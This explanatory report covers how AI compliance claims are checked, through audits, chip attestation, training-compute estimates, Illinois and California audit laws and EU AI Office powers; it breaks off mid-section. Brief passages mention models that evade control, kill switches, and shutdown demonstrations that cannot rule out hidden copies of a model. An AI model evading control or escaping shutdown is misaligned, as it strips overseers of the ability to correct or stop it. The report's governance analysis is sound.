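# Verifying compliance claims about AI: audits, treaties and hardware evidence

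## What verifying a claim about an AI system involves

Verifying a claim means checking whether it is true, as financial auditors do with company accounts and International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do with states' declarations about nuclear material. In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), most claims come from the companies that build large general-purpose models. Regulators, customers, insurers and foreign governments have reasons to want these claims checked. Existing rules rely heavily on self-reporting. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, treats self-reporting as no substitute for outside oversight.

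A compliance claim is a statement by a developer, operator or state that it has met a particular rule. Suppose one developer makes four of them:

1. It followed its published safety policy before releasing its newest model.
2. The model that outside testers examined is the model customers now use.
3. All its chips are in a country its government has approved.
4. None of its training runs exceeded a set amount of computation.

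These claims could all appear on one page of a company website, but no single document or site visit could settle them all. Four questions show how they differ. What exactly does the developer claim? What evidence supports the claim? Who could falsify that evidence? If the evidence is genuine, what does it still leave unproved?

The safety-policy claim is about conduct, and the evidence for it is meeting minutes, test reports, sign-offs and interviews with staff, nearly all produced by the developer. Someone could backdate a sign-off, but selective disclosure is easier and probably the bigger worry. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading developers, that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Even complete and honest records don't show whether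 the policy was any good. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks outsiders can check, now or soon, whether a developer followed a testing protocol, but it does not think anyone, including the people who built a model, can yet reliably verify the model's inner workings.

Whether customers are using the tested model is a narrower question, which comparing the digital fingerprints of the two model files could in principle answer. But the developer usually controls the computers that run both, so it could fingerprint one file for the testers and serve another to the public. Even if the files match, a company can change the system's behaviour by changing the filters, instructions and tools around the model. This is part of why Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

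The physical evidence for the chips' location comes from an inspector who reads serial numbers or from timed replies sent by the chips. An operator could show the inspector only the remaining chips and not mention that others have left. A chip's location also does not reveal who is using it, since a customer abroad can rent it over a network.

The claim about training runs is the hardest of the four to verify, because it is a claim that something never happened. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, distinguishes two ways a developer can break such a rule, by under-reporting a run or by not declaring it. Accurate logs of every declared run would expose under-reporting but not a run on chips that inspectors didn't know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the International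 Atomic Energy Agency and many financial auditors check declarations for both correctness (whether what was declared is true) and completeness (whether everything was declared). AI verification is weakest on completeness. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that however closely inspectors watch the known chips, undetected chips can be used to break a treaty if they have enough combined computing power.

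Researchers who design checks also treat these problems separately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) has one chapter on locating chips, another on showing that known chips are not running a large training job, and another on checking whether model evaluations are authentic.

### Audits, evaluations, inspections and certificates

People use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, and a company can gain from this. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. In an audit, an outside party compares a compliance claim with evidence and reports a conclusion. For example, putting a thousand virology questions to a model is an evaluation. An auditor would check whether the developer asked those questions before release, as its policy required, and then acted on the score. The auditor may use the evaluation as one piece of evidence.

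ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for checking products, processes and organisations, defines the other two terms. An inspection examines a thing by observation, measurement or professional judgement to determine whether it meets requirements. Counting the chips in a hall would be an example. Certification is a third party's statement that someone has demonstrated that the requirements are met. It is therefore a result of checking rather than a method, and a certificate is only as reliable as the checks behind it. According to the standard, such a statement does not by itself give a legal guarantee.

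Under the same vocabulary, if a consultant acts on a company's behalf and under its control, the work is still first-party, even if the consultant appears independent. This matters for AI because, according to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information.

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for AI audits. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out significant deception. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. On their view, an audit today can catch mistakes and some misstatements, but a developer determined to deceive its auditor might well receive a clean audit.

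### Evidence from documents and evidence from chips

Documentary evidence consists of the policies, reports, logs and declarations that the party being checked has produced. Hardware evidence gets its credibility from the physical or cryptographic properties of a chip or measuring device. Some evidence fits neither category, such as an employee's testimony or a cloud company's billing records for a developer. Both can be valuable because the developer did not produce them.

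A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these weights. The arithmetic takes place on AI chips, processors that perform enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel. Developers house these chips by the thousand in data centres, which have the power supply, cooling and networking to run them together. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Erben and colleagues. Verifiers are interested in hardware because of this bulk. Anyone with access can copy data or an algorithm, whereas chips are physical objects that can be counted, and a single company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

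A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes. If the hash of a model's weights at test time matches the hash of the weights in service, the two files are the same for all practical purposes, and nobody has to reveal the weights to show this. But a hash alone doesn't show who computed it or on which machine.

A digital signature fills part of that gap. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed a message and that nobody has altered it since. In a suitable chip, the secret identity key sits in a component called the root of trust, on which the chip's other security claims depend. The chip uses that key to produce an attestation, a signed statement about its identity and the software it has loaded. (The word is a trap. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, attestation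 means issuing a statement that requirements are met, and no chip need be involved.)

Anyone who extracts a chip's secret key could falsify its signed statements. The operator under suspicion might be able to do this because it has the chip in its own building, and so might the manufacturer, which designed the component that holds the key. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) considers confidential computing, a commercial chip feature that runs agreed code on private data without exposing the data. He thinks it is probably adequate for ordinary commercial models, but he would not rely on it against a serious attempt by the United States or China. For stronger designs, the UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert estimates that range from production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

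Even a perfectly secure chip could not verify most of the safety-policy claim. It can attest to the software it loaded, but not to whether a committee read the test results before approving a release.

### Counting the computation in a training run

The claim about training runs involves a number, and the number has a simple definition. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, the format computers use for decimals. Total FLOP measures the computation that went into a model:

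training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' theoretical peak performance that the run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

A training run on 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and used at 40% of that peak, performs 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the run performs about 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day. It reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after about 29 days and 10²⁶ after about 290.

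The inputs are realistic. Erben and colleagues give the H100's peak as close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, and put typical utilisation for language models between 20% and 60%. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP takes 58 days at 20% utilisation and 19 days at 60%.

The figure of 10²⁵ FLOP is a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than this is presumed to be among the most capable, and its provider takes on extra duties. A limit in FLOP restricts the total computation that goes into a model, however long that takes. Some proposals instead set the limit in FLOP per second, which restricts how fast a cluster can compute.

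A developer can also cheat by misreporting any factor in the formula. Training for 35 days on the cluster above, at 40% utilisation, uses about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer reports 30% utilisation, which is an ordinary figure, the total falls to about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, under the European threshold. Chips also typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer that trains in 8-bit but reports the 16-bit peak speed cuts its reported total by about half.

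A regulator can ask for estimates of training compute based on both hardware and parameters and check whether they agree. For many language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (weights) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. For Llama 3.1 405B, this formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

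Comparing the two estimates has limited value. Erben and colleagues report that honest estimates from the two methods can differ by a factor of two, and they suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as implausible. A factor of ten is the difference between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. They also acknowledge that the comparison would not detect fraud, because the developer supplies the inputs to both calculations. For direct verification, the authority or a third party it trusts would need access to the hardware.

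Honest errors in estimating compute also make it harder to tell whether a training run has crossed a threshold. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) accepts any estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith for a run that exceeded 10²⁵.

### Laws, treaties, promises and memos

The consequences of a failed check depend on the kind of document that sets the rule. A law binds everyone it covers, and the state can punish violations. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A treaty binds the states that join it, which usually have to pass their own laws before it constrains companies. Koopmanschap and Barten divide an international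 AI agreement into the rules, the institutions that enforce them, and the technical mechanisms for checking compliance. The eight schemes they compare are all still proposals.

A voluntary commitment is a promise that no legislature imposed, such as a developer's own safety policy, but it can still acquire legal consequences. For example, providers of general-purpose AI models may choose whether to sign the European Union's code of practice. If they sign, the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the code, and it may consider the commitments they have carried out when it sets a fine. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding but will guide enforcement, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

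A policy memo or expert study can supply the technical assumptions a law relies on, even though it is not legally binding. The study by Erben and colleagues opens with a disclaimer that it does not represent the Commission's position, but it came from a pool of experts who also gave input on the Commission's guidelines. The annex to those guidelines sets out the same two ways of estimating training compute, including the factor of six.

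Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have generated, and the two documents differ on whether the computation used to generate it counts toward the total. Erben and colleagues would leave it out, though they concede that a recital in the AI Act suggests otherwise. The European Commission counts it whenever the data is not publicly accessible, including the computation spent on samples the developer discarded. If a training run used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and its private training data took another 2 × 10²⁴ to generate, the model would be over the European threshold by the Commission's count but under it by Erben and colleagues'.

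## What United States audit laws ask auditors to certify

Illinois was the first American state to require developers of the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, to hire an outside auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden, describes it as the third state law on frontier developers, after California's and New York's, and the only one of the three to require an annual audit. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

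Illinois mandates audits but so far has few rules about who may perform them. In September, California set detailed rules for AI auditors, but it does not yet require any developer to hire one.

### Which developers Illinois covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires "large frontier developers" to be audited. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Later fine-tuning counts toward the operations total. The computing threshold is ten times the European Union's. A company with less revenue that trains such a model doesn't need an auditor, but it must still publish a short transparency report when it releases the model.

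The Act does not assign anyone to check whether a company has crossed the compute threshold, and it provides no method for counting operations. Auditors become involved only after a developer accepts that it has crossed the threshold. A developer that under-reports or omits a training run could therefore avoid the audit that might have revealed this.

From January 2027, large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. The statement must include names, addresses, owners and contact details. The agency may ask for more, which could presumably include computing records, but the penalty for failing to file or to correct false information is only $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

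Developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor, starting on 1 January 2028. A company that qualifies later has 90 days to comply. Developers must retain an auditor every year, but the Act sets no deadline for the auditor's report, so the first findings may appear well after January 2028.

### Following a policy and having a safe model

The framework is a document in which the developer sets out how it handles catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight,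 or evades control. A framework must cover ten matters, including how the developer defines dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights and manages risks from using its models internally, but the developer decides what to write about each.

The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with this part of the Act. The report must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, also describes the audit as a check of compliance with the section on frameworks.

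Suppose a framework commits the developer to test each new model on virology questions and to add safeguards if the model answers more than 80% of them correctly. A model scores 78% and the developer releases it without the safeguards. An auditor could certify compliance after confirming that the test took place, the score was 78% and the right executive approved the release. The auditor would not have to decide whether 80% was a sensible threshold, or whether a model that scores 78% could help someone make a weapon. The Act provides for recommendations only on how the developer can improve its processes for ensuring compliance.

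The audit arguably has to go further. It covers compliance with all of this part of the Act, which also forbids materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from a developer's models. If a developer has published a statement that its model offers no serious help with weapons, the auditor may need to find out whether that was misleading. But the Act exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. In practice, an auditor would probably ask what evidence the developer had when it made the statement, which is easier than finding out whether the statement is true.

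### What evidence an Illinois auditor can demand

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. This could include test logs, data centre records and perhaps the model itself, although the wording doesn't mention them specifically. The audit may therefore use hardware evidence but doesn't have to. For example, an auditor could ask for hashes of the tested and released model files to check whether they are the same. But the developer is not obliged to record a hash at the time of the test, and without one the auditor will probably have to rely on the developer's written account.

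An auditor and a developer could easily disagree about what is reasonably necessary. The auditor might want to rerun a dangerous-capability test, and the developer might reply that the original test report is enough to show that it followed its policy. That reply would be reasonable on a narrow view of the audit. The Act has no procedure for settling such disputes and does not list refusing access as a punishable failure. The Attorney General could still argue that an audit without the necessary materials does not meet the Act's requirements.

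A developer can also impose security rules that require the auditor to read documents on its premises, restrict note-taking, and forbid copying or removing anything. Some of this is sensible, since a leak of model weights or of instructions for making a pathogen would be worse than an incomplete audit. But the developer produces most of the evidence, and an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to notice that a document seen in March contradicts one seen in June. Experiments can help determine what model access an auditor needs to find problems, which a later section discusses.

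The Illinois General Assembly required auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models, and to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Such standards are well established for company accounts but still developing for frontier models. Illinois has no licence or register for AI auditors, so the developer is the first to judge whether its auditor is competent.

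A separate provision requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This should make it easier to compare a company's claims about successive models. But the summaries are still the company's own account, and the format doesn't authenticate the results.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The agency and the Attorney General can ask for the report, but the Act entitles them only to a redacted version. A provision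 on public records exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from disclosure, so the drafters evidently thought the state might obtain some. The developer must keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

The Act penalizes a company for failing to follow its own framework or failing to have an audit, but not for a poor audit result alone. Only the Attorney General can sue, and an unfavourable report would be useful evidence in that lawsuit. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

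### California's registered auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two bills on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 regulates the people who perform audits. A "covered AI audit" examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, according to the enacted text in the bill database of the news organisation CalMatters (*AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency.

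Registration mostly requires disclosure. The auditor supplies contact details, any accreditations, a list of the laws it audits against, a description of its services and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must identify the standards the auditor uses and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The auditor does not have to pass an examination, and the agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules.

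California, unlike Illinois, requires the auditor to describe the limitations of the audit, including any material gaps in the evidence, systems or access available. An auditor who had to trust the company's test logs, or who never got to use the model, would have to say so if that left a material gap. Illinois requires a description of the auditor's methods and the information reviewed, from which a careful reader might infer the same gaps. But in California the auditor owes this report only to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

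Much like SB 315, AB 1405 permits technical and hardware evidence but does not require any. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, so hardware evidence could become normal practice if a standards body adopted it.

California requires the auditor to keep the report, and the documentation needed to show the basis for its results, for at least ten years. Illinois lets the developer forbid the auditor from copying or keeping materials, so a firm might struggle to satisfy both states with one engagement. The firm could perhaps keep its own working notes, or hashes of the documents it read, if the developer agreed. A later investigator could at least use the hashes to check whether the developer had produced the same files again.

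Under SB 813, the same agency will give a second status, independent verification organisation (IVO), to some auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI systems' risks. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), applicants must list the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies they propose to use. This permits hardware evidence too, and the agency could write criteria that favour applicants who know how to collect it. No company has to hire an IVO. When Newsom signed the bills, the trade publication CIO Dive pointed out that companies could already seek independent testing.

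An IVO could examine whether a model is dangerous, as well as whether the company followed its procedures. Earlier versions of SB 813 relied much more heavily on examining the models themselves. In one, private bodies would have certified models as safe and withdrawn certificates from those that fell short. A certificate would have given the developer an affirmative defence if someone sued over an injury. A later version weakened this to a rebuttable presumption, meaning a court would assume the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise.

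The definition of an audit narrowed as well. In a draft that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, a covered audit could be an assessment against an "advanced safety standard". Another draft defined an audit as a check on whether a model met the minimum safety, efficacy, reliability or security requirements of state law. The enacted version defines it as an audit of internal controls.

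The protection from lawsuits also shrank. A company's audit to a recognised standard is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm. A company could show the court a clean audit, and the injured person could reply that the auditor had examined the company's procedures but never tested the model. This seems a better rule than the earlier ones, because a controls audit reveals so little about a model. A presumption of reasonable care would have rewarded developers for obtaining a certificate before anyone knew how much it was worth as evidence.

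### Newsom's order and the November recommendations

Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom brought their deadlines forward. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months before the statutory date. The registry is due by 1 December 2027 instead of January 2029, the deadline in AB 1405. The order does not change when unregistered audits become illegal, so registration will be optional for 13 months.

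The order also directed the agency to work with outside experts to answer four questions: whether large developers should have to host IVOs inside their laboratories; whether an IVO should verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file; whether frontier models should have a "kill switch" that an IVO continually checks for effectiveness; and whether developers should have to report more kinds of incident in which they lose control of a model. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) names four advisers: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI regulation at Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, who once led the White House science office; and Rob Reich of Stanford.

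The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November, dated the 16th according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an account by the Anadolu news agency. Newsom presented the report two days later. Its main recommendation is that the state, not each company, set baseline safety standards. Developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures, get sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings.

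This would change what an auditor certifies. In the virology example, the state could set the 80% threshold or reject that test, so the developer could no longer pass by meeting a weak target it had set itself. The result would still depend on whether the state had chosen good tests, and a model that passed them all could be dangerous in a way that nobody thought to test for.

The recommendations also come closer than either statute to requiring technical evidence. Developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down in an emergency, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. An inspector could watch the demonstration in a data centre, which would be better evidence than a written description of the procedure but would not rule out another copy of the model running elsewhere. Developers would also have to disclose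 how much computing they use to automate AI development, though a reported figure alone would be documentary rather than technical evidence.

The panel's recommendations need legislation to take effect. Californian legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December 2026, shortly before Newsom hands over to governor-elect Xavier Becerra. The panel would fund CalCompute, a public computing service, with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. CalMatters reports that Becerra supported funding for CalCompute during his campaign.

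### Federal rules

A developer may comply with the Illinois Act by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state agency has designated as a substitute. To qualify, the federal document must require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, on terms substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill, developers could use it as a substitute in Illinois only after the agency found that it met this condition. Congress could also override state law altogether.

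The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 would probably not qualify, because it is voluntary. President Trump and six technology companies signed it, and the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Its subject matter resembles that of the Illinois audit. But an auditor working under a voluntary agreement has no statutory right of access to a company's information, and a regulator who received a bad report would have no violation to punish.

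### When companies pay their own auditors

Under all three state statutes, the company chooses and pays its auditor. Bond issuers similarly usually pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and before the 2008 financial crisis those agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. Legislators in both states anticipated this conflict of interest and adopted different safeguards.

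| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 (criteria for IVOs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No interest or relationship likely to impair independence | No operational or management dependence on the company |
| Payment | Allowed, but not conditional on the result | Reasonable compensation allowed | Market rates allowed, but not conditional on the result |
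| Auditing one's own work | No specific rule | Prohibited | No specific rule |
| Staff who change sides | Report must disclose conflicts of interest | No recent employees of the company with material responsibility for the subject; no job talks during the audit | No specific rule |

AB 1405 is the most thorough of these. Someone who helped to run a company's safety testing can't audit that company within the next 12 months, and a firm that designed a control can't later certify it. An earlier draft of the bill, recorded by CalMatters, barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted rule applies only during the audit, so an auditor can start negotiating a job with the company the day after signing the report.

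Licensed accountants can satisfy AB 1405's independence rules by following their profession's existing standards. That makes sense for audits of internal controls, which accountants already perform in other fields, but would make less sense if California later asked auditors to judge whether models are safe.

These safeguards do little about repeat business. An auditor who owns no shares in the developer and receives a fixed fee may still want the contract next year. CalMatters reported that Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. The admission carries some weight because METR does this work itself.

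Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the case for private auditors in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argued that legislatures lack the specialised knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies left to regulate themselves are unaccountable to the public. They proposed that governments license private regulators and require companies to buy their services. The government would set the goals, and the private regulators would compete to find good ways of meeting them.

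SB 813 as enacted contains only part of this design. It lets the state designate private verifiers but omits the obligation to hire them. The November recommendations, on which Hadfield advised, would restore that obligation. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, as the bill's source.

Whether auditors compete on rigour or on price and leniency would depend on why developers hire them. If developers want a credible certificate, perhaps because insurers or large customers insist on one, they have a reason to choose a demanding auditor. If they only need to satisfy the law, they will tend to prefer a cheap, lenient one. The state could revoke the licences of lax auditors, but it would first have to detect the laxity, and it would be relying on private auditors because its own expertise is limited. It could at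 least have a second firm repeat some audits, which AB 1405's ten-year retention rule would make easier.

The panel has suggested a more direct remedy: state officials would assign evaluations to auditors, so companies would no longer choose them. The developer could still pay, but an auditor would not lose next year's work by reporting bad news. Auditors would still depend on the developer for evidence, and they could probably expect less voluntary help from a company that had not chosen them. The access rights that the panel recommends would therefore matter more than they do now.

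## How the European Commission can check a model provider

Audits in Illinois and California begin with a company hiring an auditor. In the European Union, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can itself question the provider of a general-purpose model, demand access to the model and choose the experts who test it. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026), a year after the duties they enforce.

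A hypothetical company trains a language model and calculates that the training took 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the Union. The company's figure is below that threshold, so it doesn't notify the Commission. Some months later, a former employee uses the whistleblower tool described in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* to tell the Commission that training lasted nearly two weeks longer than the company's records show.

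### The provider's own file

Even if the company's own figures are correct, it has duties under the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its guidelines use 10²³ FLOP to help identify general-purpose models that generate text. The company must therefore "draw up and keep up-to-date technical documentation", as quoted in Digital Watch's *The implementation of the EU AI Act*. Under Annex XI of the Act, this documentation includes the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data, training time and computation. The company gives it to the AI Office on request.

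The company must also keep records of how it estimated its compute, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*. Suppose it used both methods in the guidelines, one based on chips and the other on parameters and tokens. For the first, it recorded 8,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation for 31 days, which comes to 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For the second, it recorded 120 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens, and six times their product is also 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

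If the former employee is right, the run lasted 44 days and used 17 trillion tokens. Both methods then give about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold. The company could have hidden this by changing one input to each calculation.

According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the permitted error is 30% of the reported estimate, which makes a smaller discrepancy hard to punish. The company's estimate therefore allows for a true figure of up to 1.1 × 10²⁵. If the true figure were 1.05 × 10²⁵, the Commission might prove that the model was over the threshold but still struggle to show that the original estimate was improper. The employee's figure is outside the margin, so the company would have more to explain.

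Other records could help to settle which account is right:

| Record | What it could show | Who could falsify it | What it would leave unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduling logs | Which chips worked on the run, and for how long | The provider | Whether part of the run took place on another cluster |
| Cloud invoices | How many chip-hours the provider bought | The provider, unless the cloud company confirms them | What the chips were computing |
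| Training logs and saved copies of the unfinished model | How many training steps the run completed, and how many tokens each step used | The provider | Whether the provider withheld later logs and copies |
| The finished model's weights | The number of parameters | The provider, by handing over a different model | The number of tokens |

A cloud company's accounts would probably be the best of these, because the model provider did not write them. But Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission request information only from model providers, so the Commission might have to rely on the cloud company to share them voluntarily.

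### External evaluators and model reports

If the company had calculated 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would have had two weeks to notify the Commission. It could then have argued that its model was an exception, since the threshold creates only a presumption. According to Mondaq, the Commission can also classify a model as carrying systemic risk on other technical criteria, so a provider with a low compute figure may still have the extra duties. These duties include evaluating the model, reducing its risks, protecting it from theft and reporting serious incidents.

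The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in 2025, describes one way to carry out these duties. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter agrees to send the AI Office a model report before putting a model on the market. The report describes the model, the risks the company looked for, its test results and safeguards, and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. Although the company writes the report itself, it is more useful to a regulator than a general safety policy because the Commission can compare it with the specific model it describes.

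Signatories must also have independent external evaluators test the model, and include any available reports from them. A company need not use external evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a similar one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found no one qualified. In either case the AI Office has to judge the company's explanation. The company also chooses the evaluators, so they have much the same reason to please it as the American auditors do.

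Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has described external testing of very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Act is less definite. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models and conduct adversarial testing, and a recital refers to "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate. Providers that have not signed the Code must show that they comply by other adequate means, according to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. Such a provider could argue that good internal tests are enough. OpenAI and Anthropic would find this argument harder to make because both have signed.

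In the hypothetical case, none of this evidence exists. The company wrongly estimated that its compute was below the threshold, so it wrote no model report and hired no external evaluator. Because of this error, the Commission lacks most of the other documents it might have used to check the model.

### A request for information

The Commission would probably begin by asking for the compute records. Under Article 91, it can demand the technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

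The possibility of a fine makes the answers somewhat better evidence than a voluntary statement. If the company repeats its figure of 31 days and the Commission later finds records for 44, it can fine the company for the false answer itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the information power the foundation of the enforcement system. The power doesn't authenticate the records, though, and the Commission would still need some way to discover that an answer was false.

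The Commission may not be able to inspect a model provider unannounced. Mondaq describes a power to inspect premises and interview people in cases about AI systems, the products that companies build from models, but mentions no equivalent for the models themselves. Perhaps the Commission could obtain some relevant records while inspecting a chatbot made by the same company, but it would first need a reason to investigate the chatbot, and the inspection would have to stay within that subject.

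### Access to the model

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can also do so to investigate systemic risk, for instance after a formal alert from the Commission's scientific panel. The second ground applies only to models with systemic risk, and the company disputes that this model is one. The first ground is therefore safer in the hypothetical case, and it requires the Commission to ask questions before it asks for access.

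Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to request access to a model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. With API access alone, an evaluator could question the model and read its answers but not see how it produced them.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows the Commission to request access to a model's weights and hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while someone is using it. The Commission can ask for "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and more if the evaluation calls for it. It must specify the technical means and the deadline in its decision, and the access must be appropriate to the purpose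 of the evaluation. The provider may not impose constraints that materially impede the work.

The Commission can also tell the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. A provider that could read the test questions might train the model to answer them, or learn which weaknesses the regulator suspected. With the provider's logs off, the evaluators would need to keep good records of their own in case the provider later disputed the results.

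Even this much access would leave the hypothetical case unresolved. The evaluators could confirm that the model has 120 billion parameters, but they couldn't read the number of training tokens from the finished weights. If tests showed that the model was surprisingly capable for its declared compute, the company might reply that it had better data or a more efficient training method, which could well be true. Training code, logs and saved copies of the unfinished model would be more informative. The implementing rules mention hosting infrastructure but not the cluster that trained the model, so the company might argue that access to "the model" does not include that cluster. The Commission could still request the training records under Article 91.

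### The Commission's experts

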